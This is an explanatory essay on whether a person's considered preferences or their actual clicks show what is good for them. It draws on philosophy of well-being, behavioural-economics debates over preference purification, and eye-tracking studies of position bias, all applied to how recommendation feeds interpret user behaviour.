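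A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug but doesn't want that craving to determine what he does. He closely resembles Harsanyi's addict, but second-order desires can be as ill-informed as any others. A man may wish he liked opera so that he can impress a woman, without knowing that she hates it. A considered preference also doesn't require a second-order desire. Dave would choose a cat if he knew more, but he has no desires about his desires on the subject. Railton's formula sounds like Frankfurt's because it also involves wanting to want something, but it refers to what the informed self wants, and the actual person may have no such attitude.

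A considered preference doesn't have to be admirable, either. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice when he adds up what is good for society, but he says they may well be among a person's true preferences. Railton borrows David Hume's "sensible knave", who understands exactly what justice requires and asks why he should care. More facts wouldn't reform the knave, and more self-control might help him steal. Railton also warns against treating whatever a person prizes most as a moral value, since that would give moral value to pets and mementos.

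Considered preference has a closer and more controversial relation to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is good *for* a person, as opposed to what is beautiful or morally good. On full-information accounts, a person's considered preferences, or some of them, determine what is good for that person. Hedonists say that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and objective-list theorists say that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, can be good for people whether or not they want them. Even people who favour full-information accounts have to leave out some preferences, since people also want things for the sake of others. Sobel admits that philosophers have found it hard to say exactly which informed desires count towards a person's own good. One can therefore ask what a user would want on reflection without deciding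 whether getting it would make the user's life better.

### Comparing lives one hasn't led

The best-known attack on these accounts is Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, from 1994. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on how their informed self would rank the lives open to them.
2. Nobody can judge some of these lives without experiencing them.
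3. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So no single informed self could experience all the lives accurately and then rank them.

If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will affect how it experiences the later ones. Someone who enters a convent after thirty years of running a casino won't experience it as a girl from a devout village would. Sobel therefore considers a version with amnesia, in which the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a hundred lives might drive a person mad. It would also give them an outlook they didn't have while living any of those lives, so they might misjudge them all.

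Sobel also worries that, because people's outlooks change, each moment of a life would have a different informed self, and these selves may disagree. Another of Sobel's worries is that an informed self that has known something close to perfection might conclude that its limited counterpart would be better off dead, much as people might despair at the prospect of living with severe brain damage.

*Against utilitarianism* outlines Sobel's argument and several replies to it. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, denied that assessing a life requires adopting its viewpoint, since knowing facts about the life might be enough. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 master's thesis, had the informed self compare lives in pairs and accepted a rough ranking, since most people can't rank even ice-cream flavours more precisely. A commenter suggested that some pairs of lives have no ranking, so a good theory shouldn't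 invent one. The essay that crazy88 co-wrote proposes a parliament of many informed versions of one person, who vote and bargain. This means no member has to remember every life, but each may overrate or underrate what it knows because it hasn't lived the other lives.

These replies give considerable support to a rough, incomplete version of the idea, but less to *defining* a person's good by a complete ranking of lives. crazy88's essay offers its parliament only as a way to estimate what someone values.

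### The authority of a stranger

Connie Rosati, writing in 1995, raised a different problem. Even if an informed self could rank everything, why should anybody listen to it? Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, sets out an argument that comes to this:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about.
2. To understand all the options, the informed self may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
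3. With these capacities it may come to care about different things, and the person may not care what it wants.
4. So the fact that the informed self wants something for the person doesn't make it good for them.

In one example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must empathise with them to understand how this makes them feel. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what her informed self wants. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. He now wants his unconverted self to convert too, and the unconverted self can reasonably decline. Zhuang makes a similar point about a man who feels nothing at a concert, though his informed self loves music.

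Sarch (2010) disputes the opening premise, concluding that none of Rosati's five arguments for a link between a person's good and what the person is capable of caring about succeeds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps the link but counts people's ideals as part of what moves them now, so a tactless woman who would like to be kinder has some reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. Noggle would tie a person's good to the central concerns that make them who they are, not to every desire they could acquire. Rosati herself is not certain of her argument. According to Shemmer, she allows that an informed self might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint answers the concerns that led people to look for such a standpoint.

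How much the informed self's preferences should count depends largely on how that self differs from the actual person. It would be foolish to ignore an informed self that differs only in knowing about the cherry allergy, but if it also has a new religion and a new temperament, the person could fairly ask why its preferences should matter.

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also from 1995, covers this family of theories as a whole. *Against utilitarianism* describes him as largely agreeing with Sobel but relying more on practical difficulties. To judge well, the informed self needs more information than a human being could absorb in one lifetime, or even several. If a theory counted only what science had discovered so far, a person's good would change as science advanced. For example, a patient in 1850 couldn't have had a considered preference for an antibiotic, however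 badly he needed one.

*Against utilitarianism* replies that an ideal mind needn't have human limits, and that nothing in physics rules out a mind with a larger capacity. This may answer Loeb's objection, but it strengthens Rosati's, because people have less reason to regard the informed self as a version of themselves the further it exceeds human limits.

### Tonight's feed

Most of these arguments concern whole lives, and a feed presents much smaller choices. Norlin contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating the licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, so the same person can try both and compare them. The cyclist could likewise watch a film about herons on Monday and a quarrel about the bridge on Tuesday, then compare them on Wednesday with her tastes unchanged. Sobel's claim that one experience spoils another is still true of jokes and detective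 stories, but she could still compare most posts.

Rosati's objection is also much weaker here. The woman hardly becomes a different person by learning that "Bridge to close for two years" is about a foreign bridge. And instead of Loeb's vast amount of information, she needs only what she would learn by reading the posts and seeing how she felt the next day. Norlin thinks Rosati herself might accept an account that required only what a person is capable of knowing.

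The conditional fallacy, however, becomes a bigger problem. People open posts largely to find out what is in them. A woman who already knew all of that evening's headlines, punchlines and football scores would have hardly any reason to look at her feed, so for herself she would probably want to close the app. Only Railton's version gives a sensible answer, because in it the informed woman chooses for her actual self, who hasn't heard the news.

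Even with full information, the cyclist would still need a rule for choosing. Suppose she would come to love lectures on bridge engineering after watching a dozen, but the first few would bore her. Her informed self, having seen all twelve, might recommend a lecture tonight to start her education, or the pruning guide she would enjoy straight away. Griffin would presumably say that one lecture alone wouldn't benefit her, but that a planned course might. Anyone building a recommender to serve considered preferences has to choose a rule for such cases, and they can't find that rule by learning more about the lectures.

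Sobel's worry about disagreeing selves can arise on a smaller scale within one evening. By midnight, the viewer who planned to stop after two episodes may sincerely believe that tomorrow's meeting doesn't matter, so she isn't acting against her judgement when she keeps watching. The self-control condition can't be applied until somebody decides whether her earlier or later judgement counts as hers, and some philosophers and economists doubt that there is a single true preference.

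The objections about whole lives also apply to choosing a feed for years, because the feed might change the person who chose it. One evening of quarrels leaves the cyclist much as she was, but ten years of them might change her friends, her politics and how long she can follow an argument. Ten years of engineering lectures might change her just as much in other ways. Each of the women she might become could approve of the feed she had, so it isn't obvious which of them should advise her now.

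## Whether the considered choice is the person's true preference

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. They first asked each person to choose a snack for delivery at a stated time a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and a Dutch nut snack. They returned at that time with plenty of every snack and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked what each person would like now.

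A week ahead, 99 people chose fruit and 101 chose an unhealthy snack. On the day, about 70 of the 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while about five of the 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from about half to more than four-fifths.

The workers already knew what apples and Mars bars were like, so missing information doesn't explain the switch. A failure to foresee hunger doesn't explain it either. One group of fifty made both choices in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, so they could predict their later hunger from how hungry they already were. Eleven chose fruit for the following week, and nine of them switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare such people to smokers who promise to give up after one last cigarette. They know how strong the craving is, but they demand more self-control of their future selves than of themselves now.

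Calling fruit the considered choice assumes that the workers still thought on the day that they ought to have it, and took the chocolate on impulse. They might simply have changed their minds. Hunger also affected what people chose for the following week. Among those choosing a snack to eat after lunch, 26% picked an unhealthy one when asked just after lunch, and 44% did when asked in the late afternoon.

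### An agent inside a shell

Many economists deal with such conflicts by preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method relies on a false picture of people.

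Their leading example of the method comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* begins with a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, so the cafeteria's director affects what they eat however she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein want her to arrange it so that customers are better off by their own judgement, meaning the judgement they would reach with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

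The director can follow the advice only if a customer with those powers would rank cake and fruit the same way however they were displayed. Otherwise there would be no single ranking to follow. Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent always ranks the options consistently, but the shell gives it faulty information or fails to carry out its decisions. The agent is only a model, but purification requires people to have the capacity it represents, and no psychological theory explains how that capacity would work. A psychologist can explain why cake sells better at the front of the counter by showing how the display directs attention, and calling one distribution of attention correct and the others errors adds nothing to that explanation.

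A defender might say that the inner agent is what Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective part of the mind, and that the shell is the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues think this fits the theory badly. System 2 evolved later and is mostly used when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent ranking on its own.

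They also doubt that perfect reasoning would produce a true preference. Joe is an ordinary customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's tastes and feelings, plus Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may have no correct rate for trading health against enjoyment. If his values don't supply one, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front. His choices would then vary with the display just as Joe's do, and the cafeteria director couldn't learn from them what Joe really prefers.

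On this view, people can still make mistakes. Some households pay more for electricity than a rival supplier would charge them for the same product. Infante and colleagues call this an error because price provides an independent standard. They also allow that a model with two conflicting systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. The user who opened an article about the wrong bridge made a mistake much like the one about tariffs. But there is no independent standard for judging whether another hour of videos is worth being tired for.

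### Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification does not require an inner "Econ," Thaler and Sunstein's name for the unfailingly rational being of conventional economics. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Anyone who knows this can infer that he would prefer fruit to cake if he were free of the flaw that leads to the binges. This inference relies on facts about Joe as a whole and does not depend on any process inside him that would produce the preference.

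Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, responded by describing Joe's outlook in more detail. He cares about his health and his waistline, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too slavishly to past resolutions. Hungry at the counter, he decides that this is a moment for spontaneity. In front of the mirror he weighs the same things differently and regrets the cake, though he might equally have regretted the fruit if he had been too short of money to buy cake. Hausman's view requires that Joe be clearly right at the mirror and confused at the counter. Asking Joe which is the real him doesn't help, because his answer probably depends on where he is when asked.

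Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that decades of research have cast doubt on the idea of an unbiased setting. People sometimes choose one option over another in a direct choice, yet put a higher price on the rejected option when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased, so it is unclear which reveals the true preference.

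### Coherence without an inner agent

In a later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) sets aside the question of how a rational preference would arise. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which is reasoning correctly, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. A friend could make someone structurally rational by pointing out a contradiction and suggesting how to resolve it, even if the person did little reasoning of their own. Beck defines purified preferences as the ones a person would have if their attitudes fitted together but otherwise changed as little as possible.

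Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing fruit over cake and that the choice is up to him. Structural rationality then requires him to intend to choose fruit. But he intends to choose cake, so his attitudes are inconsistent. Replacing that one intention makes them consistent, and Joe then prefers fruit. We can explain this preference without referring to a hidden agent or a shell.

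But Joe could also remove the clash by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck accepts that two ways of resolving a clash can be equally close to a person's actual attitudes, and would break the tie with outside evidence, such as the common belief that health is generally good for people. This makes sense only if preferences are evidence of what is good for someone, and satisfying them isn't what *makes* a life go well. Beck takes that view, but still gives coherent preferences more weight than general beliefs. If Joe's attitudes were already coherent and he liked cake, Beck wouldn't overrule him because of the belief about health.

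Conflicts over time are harder for this account. The requirement that Joe breaks concerns what he intends and believes at a single moment. A worker who planned last week to have fruit and has since dropped the plan may have coherent attitudes on both days. If so, the worker has not broken the requirement, and it doesn't settle which day's preference counts.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have consistent preferences and that purifiers needn't assume an inner agent, but thinks that purification often fails. She imagines someone choosing between two flats at the same price. One is small and tasteful with a short commute. The other is large and tacky with a long commute, but close to nature. The person wants the small flat after an annoying journey, and the large one when in an estate agent's office full of pictures of nature. Even if rationality requires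 them to settle on one flat, that doesn't mean their desires already favour one. They may have no exact view of how much extra space is worth ten more minutes of commuting, and until they form one, there may be no fact about which flat they truly prefer. Thoma uses "the precision fallacy" to mean inferring that someone has a precise preference because they ought to have one. Her argument doesn't count against purification where a person's desires are clear and their choice failed to serve them.

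### Counting only the choices that agree

If a person may have no true preference, economists need another way to judge what is better for them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose respecting people's choices "because they are choices", without any theory of the wants behind them.

They describe each occasion of choice as a menu $A$ together with an *ancillary condition* $d$. This is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser wouldn't count as relevant when judging what is good for the person. The position of the cake on the counter is one example, and the time at which somebody chooses is another. Let $C(A,d)$ stand for whatever the person chooses. Then $x$ counts as better than $y$ if

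$$y \notin C(A,d) \quad \text{for every admissible } (A,d) \text{ in which } A \text{ contains both } x \text{ and } y$$

In words, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

This ranks fruit and unhealthy snacks for about 125 of the 200 workers in Amsterdam. Around 96 took an unhealthy snack both times, and around 29 took fruit both times. The other 75 or so switched, so neither option counts as better for them. Bernheim and Rangel see a case for trusting either choice. A person choosing in advance is away from temptation, but perhaps people can properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. The choices alone can't settle that dispute, so they prefer to leave it open.

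The word "admissible" leaves economists some room for judgment. They may exclude choices where something clearly went wrong, such as one based on misunderstood information. They must also decide which circumstances are part of the option itself. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the option, so a person who wants chocolate when hungry and fruit when full isn't being inconsistent. They admit that other economists may decide differently.

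Ferreira points out in *Which choices merit deference?* that this cautious criterion ranks fewer and fewer pairs of options as observations accumulate, because a single contrary choice removes a pair. With two choices per person, the loss is moderate. A platform with ten thousand clicks per user would probably find that most people have at some time chosen almost every kind of post over almost every other, so the criterion would rank very few of them.

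### The choices people want respected

Ferreira would let people decide which of their own choices count as evidence of what is better for them. A choice counts only if it is *confirmed*, meaning that the person would want to make it again in the same circumstances, as of the time when their welfare is being judged. Suppose Norah picks an apple for next week but takes a Snickers on the day, and later says she would want to choose the Snickers in both situations. The Snickers is then better for her by her own judgement, although an economist who trusted only calm deliberation would have recommended the apple.

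People distinguish between what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. In a study by Benjamin and colleagues that Ferreira cites, 929 people answered both questions about imaginary choices, such as between a job that allows more sleep and one that pays more. The two answers differed in 28% of about 7,300 cases.

Ferreira argues that this method respects people's sovereignty over their own lives better than Bernheim and Rangel's does. Respecting Norah doesn't require respecting every choice she has made. If she ordered pork chops for years and then switched to the vegetable roast in 2021 out of concern for animals, her old orders conflict with her new ones, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't rank the two dishes. Under Ferreira's method, Norah can settle the ranking by confirming only her recent orders. Consistent choices may also mislead. Someone who smokes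 at every opportunity has unambiguously chosen smoking, but more than half of smokers in Great Britain say they want to quit. For those smokers, Ferreira's criterion doesn't rank smoking above not smoking.

Answers can mislead too, since people may lie, misunderstand the question or reply from a passing mood. In one of Ferreira's examples, Norah loved last Wednesday's theatre matinee but spent last night binge-drinking, so she says she wouldn't want to go again today. A friend who took this as her lasting view might wrongly leave her out next week. Ferreira therefore recommends favourable conditions for important questions, such as giving people information, asking in several ways and reminding them of later consequences. This brings the criterion close to considered preference, except that an actual person gives the answer. Sobel's and Rosati's objections to idealised selves have much less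 force here because nobody has to work out what an idealised Norah would want.

### Midnight and breakfast

Suppose the cyclist habitually scrolls until midnight. One morning she deletes the app to keep her evening free, but by ten that night she has reinstalled it, and at midnight she is still scrolling. She has made two conflicting choices about the same evening.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither evening above the other. An economist could get a ranking by excluding the midnight choice. But the person choosing hasn't misunderstood anything, so the only ground for excluding it would be that she lacked self-control, which is the point in dispute. Treating her tiredness as part of the option, as one might treat hunger, wouldn't produce a ranking either, because both choices are about the same evening, when she is tired.

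Ferreira's criterion does give a ranking, but the result can depend on when somebody asks her:

| When she answers | Would she want to scroll again? | Would she want to delete the app again? | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| At breakfast | No | Yes | Evening without the feed |
| At midnight, enjoying it | Yes | No | Evening with the feed |
| At midnight, wishing she could stop | No | Yes | Evening without the feed |

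Ferreira accepts that the method is most reliable about what people prefer at the moment they answer. But then whoever decides when to ask them can determine the result. Hausman faces the same difficulty in the case of Joe's mirror.

Her answer at midnight is still very informative, because her clicks could be identical whether she wishes she could stop or is happy to go on. If she wishes she could stop, she agrees with what she thought at breakfast, and she resembles Harsanyi's addict, who judges that he would be better off without his habit. That is a good reason to call the morning choice her true preference, and even Infante and colleagues might allow it, given what they concede about drug users. If she is enjoying herself and thinks the evening is worth the lost sleep, nobody has shown that she is making a mistake, and she may have no settled preference between the two kinds of evening.

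### Who decides

If the company that runs the app acted on her morning preference and closed her feed at eleven every night, she could fairly complain of paternalism, since the company would be overriding her choice for her own good.

Purifiers usually answer that they are only helping people reach their own goals. Thoma calls this means paternalism, as opposed to paternalism that imposes goals on people. She argues that this defence fails when a person's goals don't settle the matter, because someone else then has to decide and will tend to apply their own values. Thaler and Sunstein, for instance, tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier food, without offering a model of preferences that supports this. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to favour health, but she objects to pretending that such a policy merely follows each person's own wishes. She wants anyone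 who adds such values to do so openly and under democratic control. Otherwise, she thinks they should use a framework like Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves unclear cases open and so justifies fewer interventions.

Someone can also accept purification and still object to nudging. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman did both, writing with Welch in 2010. Hausman and Welch thought that steering people by anything other than rational persuasion can reduce their control over their own choices, even when it leaves them better off.

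A company can't easily avoid this dispute by following clicks. In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, some food has to go at the front, and its position affects what people choose. They conclude that a well-meaning director can't avoid paternalism. A director who puts cake at the front because it sells isn't being paternalistic, since she isn't trying to improve anyone's life, but she still influences what people eat.

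A company that follows clicks is also deciding which choices count. Suppose a caterer in the Amsterdam offices had recorded only what people took on the day. That caterer would have concluded that about 83% preferred unhealthy snacks, while one who took orders a week in advance would have found an even split. Neither would have interfered with anyone's choice, but each would have ignored one set of choices. A company that ranks posts by engagement is in much the same position as the first caterer. Its data come from what people do while they are scrolling, and a weighted sum of likes, replies and reports on each post doesn't include a user's later decision to delete the app.

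Ferreira suggests a way to help some people without overruling the rest. A government could leave smoking legal, offer free consultations with specialist doctors to smokers who want to quit, and direct any nudges only at those smokers. Similarly, a company could offer an eleven o'clock cut-off only to users who say they want one.

The company would still have to decide whether a user who accepts the cut-off at breakfast may cancel it at midnight. Infante and colleagues mention Sugden's 2004 proposal to respect people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. They add that citizens who know their choices vary with the context might still want others to respect those choices. That is a reason to offer the cyclist both the feed and the cut-off, but it doesn't settle whether she may cancel the cut-off. Letting her cancel may make it useless at midnight, while preventing her from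 cancelling blocks a choice that she may want the company to respect.

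## Unnoticed options and misjudged headlines

The disputes over Joe's cake and the cyclist's midnight scrolling are about which of a person's choices to respect. A click can also mislead simply because the person missed a better option or misjudged a headline. The cyclist never saw the clearer video on brake cables two screens down, and the reader who clicked "Bridge to close for two years" thought it meant a different bridge.

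### Choosing from what one notices

Standard revealed preference theory assumes that people consider every available option. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, work out what choices show without that assumption. In their model, a person has a fixed ranking of the options and picks the highest-ranked one among those she considers, which form her consideration set.

This alone would permit any behaviour at all, since one could always say that she took an option because she overlooked the rest. The economists therefore add a rule: removing an option that she didn't notice leaves her consideration set as it was. If $\Gamma(S)$ is what she notices on menu $S$, and $S \setminus x$ is the same menu without $x$, then

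$$\text{if } x \notin \Gamma(S), \text{ then } \Gamma(S \setminus x) = \Gamma(S)$$

Many ordinary habits obey the rule, such as reading only the first page of search results or comparing only the three cheapest suppliers.

Suppose a feed offers the cyclist a map of a new cycle route ($a$), a review of bicycle lights ($b$), and a recipe for plum cake ($c$). She opens the map. When the feed offers only the map and the recipe, she opens the recipe.

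If she hadn't noticed the review, she would have opened the map again after the review was removed. She didn't open the map again, so she must have noticed the review. Since she noticed both and opened the map, she prefers the map.

Her choices don't show whether she prefers the map to the recipe, because two different explanations are consistent with them. Perhaps her screen shows two posts at a time and she never scrolls. Removing the review then brings the recipe onto the screen, and she opens it because she likes it best. Or perhaps the app sorts posts by topic, and she looks only at the topic with the most posts. Without the review, cycling and cooking have one post each, and the app happens to open on cooking. She sees only the recipe and opens it, though she would have preferred the map.

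| | Notices with all three posts | Notices without the review | A ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two posts on the screen | Map, review | Map, recipe | Recipe, map, review |
| One topic at a time | Map, review | Recipe | Map, recipe, review |

Her preferences are stable in both stories, but an observer who assumed that she saw every option would find her inconsistent, because her choices violate the weak axiom.

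The rule about unnoticed options is less reliable in a feed than in a shop. An advertisement can fill half the screen without the cyclist noticing it. If the app removes the advertisement, another post moves up and she may open that one. An observer using the model would then wrongly conclude that she had noticed the advertisement and rejected it.

### The second aisle

Inattention can also mislead Bernheim and Rangel's cautious criterion, which ranks one option above another when a person never chooses the other while the first is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues show this with a supermarket that sells four products, say cornflakes, muesli, oats and tea. The first aisle has room for two products, but the cornflakes and muesli boxes are too big to share it. The shop puts cornflakes and oats there whenever it has them, and adds tea only if space is left over. A shopper likes tea best,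 then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but she visits only the first aisle. She therefore never buys muesli when cornflakes are available, and the criterion ranks cornflakes above muesli even though she prefers muesli.

| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Cornflakes, oats | Oats | |
| All but cornflakes | Muesli, oats | Muesli | Oats above cornflakes |
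| Muesli and tea | Muesli, tea | Tea | Muesli above oats |

She never buys muesli while the shop has cornflakes, because the muesli is then in the aisle she skips. If the shop has only those two products, she buys cornflakes. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she prefers muesli. The reversals in the table correctly rank muesli above oats and oats above cornflakes. Bernheim and Rangel would let an economist adjust for an option she didn't know she had, but the economist would first have to find out that she skips the second aisle. A platform that always places quarrels above gardening could similarly misjudge which of the two its users prefer.

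### When nobody changes their mind

The method works only on people who reverse their choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that someone whose choices always obey the weak axiom reveals no preference in their model, because she may have noticed only what she chose. A man who buys a pastry every morning, whatever else the kiosk sells, may prefer pastry or may never have noticed the fruit.

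Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the limited-attention model to an earlier experiment with ten options, which make 45 possible pairs. For 63% of the participants, they couldn't recover the ranking of a single pair. They propose the modest extra assumption that people compare at least two options before they choose.

To see how this helps, suppose a customer makes three choices:

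- pastry, from pastry and fruit
- pastry, from pastry, porridge and yoghurt
- porridge, from porridge and yoghurt

She never reverses a choice, so we can't infer any of her preferences under the original model. If we assume she always compares at least two options, we can infer that she prefers pastry to fruit and porridge to yoghurt. On the menu of three, she must have compared pastry with porridge, yoghurt or both. If she compared it with porridge, she prefers pastry to porridge and therefore also to yoghurt. If she didn't, she compared it with yoghurt directly and preferred pastry. She prefers pastry to yoghurt in either case, but we can't tell whether she prefers it to porridge.

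With this assumption, Freer and Nosratabadi recovered at least five pairs for every participant and an average of nine, up from about one without it. Nine is a third of what they could have recovered if everyone had noticed everything. The assumption reduced accuracy only slightly, since fewer than 1% of the participants who fitted the original model failed to fit the new one.

Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that the original model fits any pattern of choices among three options, so no experiment with three posts could refute it. They study stricter versions, including one in which people look only at the options that take the least effort to consider. Under that version, the cyclist's reversal reveals a complete ranking, with the recipe first, the map second and the review last. That ranking is correct if she has a small screen and never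 scrolls, but wrong if she looks at one topic at a time and likes the map best. To infer more from her choices, an observer has to assume more about her attention or measure it, for example with eye tracking, as Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest.

### Where people look before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. Some questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan, and others asked for a fact, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase produced usable recordings of 29 students.

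The searchers mostly read the results from the top and often stopped early. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second result in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the fifth in 9%. Eye trackers miss some glances, but many of these clicks probably involved no comparison. Even Freer and Nosratabadi's modest assumption may therefore be too strong for people using a search engine.

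In a second phase, the researchers secretly rearranged Google's results. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole page reversed. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked from its title and snippet, the few lines of text beneath the title. The next table counts the searches in which a student clicked on just one of the top two results.

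| | Judges preferred the top result | Judges preferred the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 19 clicked top, 1 clicked second | 5 clicked top, 2 clicked second |
| Top two swapped | 15 clicked top, 1 clicked second | 10 clicked top, 7 clicked second |

In the normal order, students picked the better result 19 times out of 20 when it was at the top, but only twice out of seven when it was second. If position made no difference, the two rates would have been about equal. The counts are small, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Failure to notice the second result can't explain much of it either, because students looked at the top two results about equally often. The researchers called the effect *trust bias*. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer account by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, presents trust in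 Google as a conjecture about its cause.

The students did respond to quality. When the results were shown in reverse order, the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03, further down the page. But they also chose results that the judges thought worse. A click therefore depends on the surrounding results as well as the result itself.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) similarly found that students strongly favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. The two findings are hardly independent, since five of the paper's six authors had also worked on the 2005 paper and the design was the same.

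Two other teams ran versions of the experiment. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, had 30 science undergraduates in Dublin use an imitation of Google. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks in first place and 10% when the team reversed the list. Google's tenth result went from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. Yet when other students were shown the same results in shuffled order and asked to rank them, they largely agreed with Google, so the best results weren't hard to recognise.

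The effect was weaker in a German replication from 2016. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, tested 25 students and found that Google's top-ranked result still got about half of the first clicks when the order was reversed and it appeared at the bottom of the page, compared with up to 80% when it appeared at the top. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. Most of them were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they may have been unusually careful searchers. Each team found some effect of position, but with samples this small it is hard to say how strong it is.

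### Looking without clicking

A result low on the page could miss out on clicks because people don't see it or because they see it and pass it over. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, separated these by moving the best result to different positions on a page of search results and tracking the eyes of 18 people. On the tasks that asked for a piece of information, they found:

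| Position of the best result | Looked at it | Clicked on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 22% | 0% |

Most people never saw the best result when it was at the bottom of the page. Nearly everyone saw it when it was in fourth place, but fewer than one in five clicked on it. Even a platform that knew exactly what each user had seen would misread many of these clicks.

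Guan and Cutrell suspect that people defer to the search engine's judgement. Keane and colleagues think people may instead be *satisficing*, or taking the first result that seems good enough. They mention experiments in which the same bias appeared with plain lists of text.

In a much larger study, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023) showed 3,196 people pages of results about Covid-19. They put the accurate results in random order, so the ones at the top were no better on average. Each step down the page cut the odds of a click by about 16%, which leaves a result in tenth place with roughly a fifth of the odds of one at the top. But people rated the higher results no more trustworthy than the lower ones, so they don't seem to take a high rank as a sign of accuracy. They might still trust a search engine to put the most *relevant* result first,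 which is the kind of trust Joachims and colleagues had in mind.

If people satisfice, a click shows that a result looked good enough but gives little information about the results below it. If they defer to the ranking, the click partly reflects the system's own guess about what they want.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Citing Samuelson's theory, Joachims and colleagues proposed treating a click as a choice among the results a person had probably seen. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, she most likely saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time. However, the method can only favour a lower result over a higher one. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) says that a system that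 learns from such comparisons tends to reverse its own ranking.

A later method corrects the click rates themselves. It assumes that people click on a post if they see it and it appeals to them:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times \text{appeal}$$

Here a post's appeal is the probability that someone who sees it will click on it, and its chance of being seen depends only on its position in the feed. Suppose 80% of users see the top post, which has an appeal of 0.1, and 20% see a post further down, which has an appeal of 0.3.

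| | Appeal | Seen by | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance of being seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top post | 0.1 | 80% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Lower post | 0.3 | 20% | 6% | 0.3 |

Raw clicks rank the less appealing post first. Dividing each post's clicks by its chance of being seen recovers the right order. In practice, the system weights each click, so a click on the top post counts as 1.25 and a click on the lower one as 5.

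The company can estimate how likely users are to see each position by shuffling posts at random. If the top post gets 8% of clicks in its usual position and 2% in a lower one, people must be four times as likely to see the top position, since the post hasn't changed. This ratio is enough to rank the posts. But the estimates become less reliable far down the page. If only 1% of users see a position, each click there counts as a hundred, including accidental ones.

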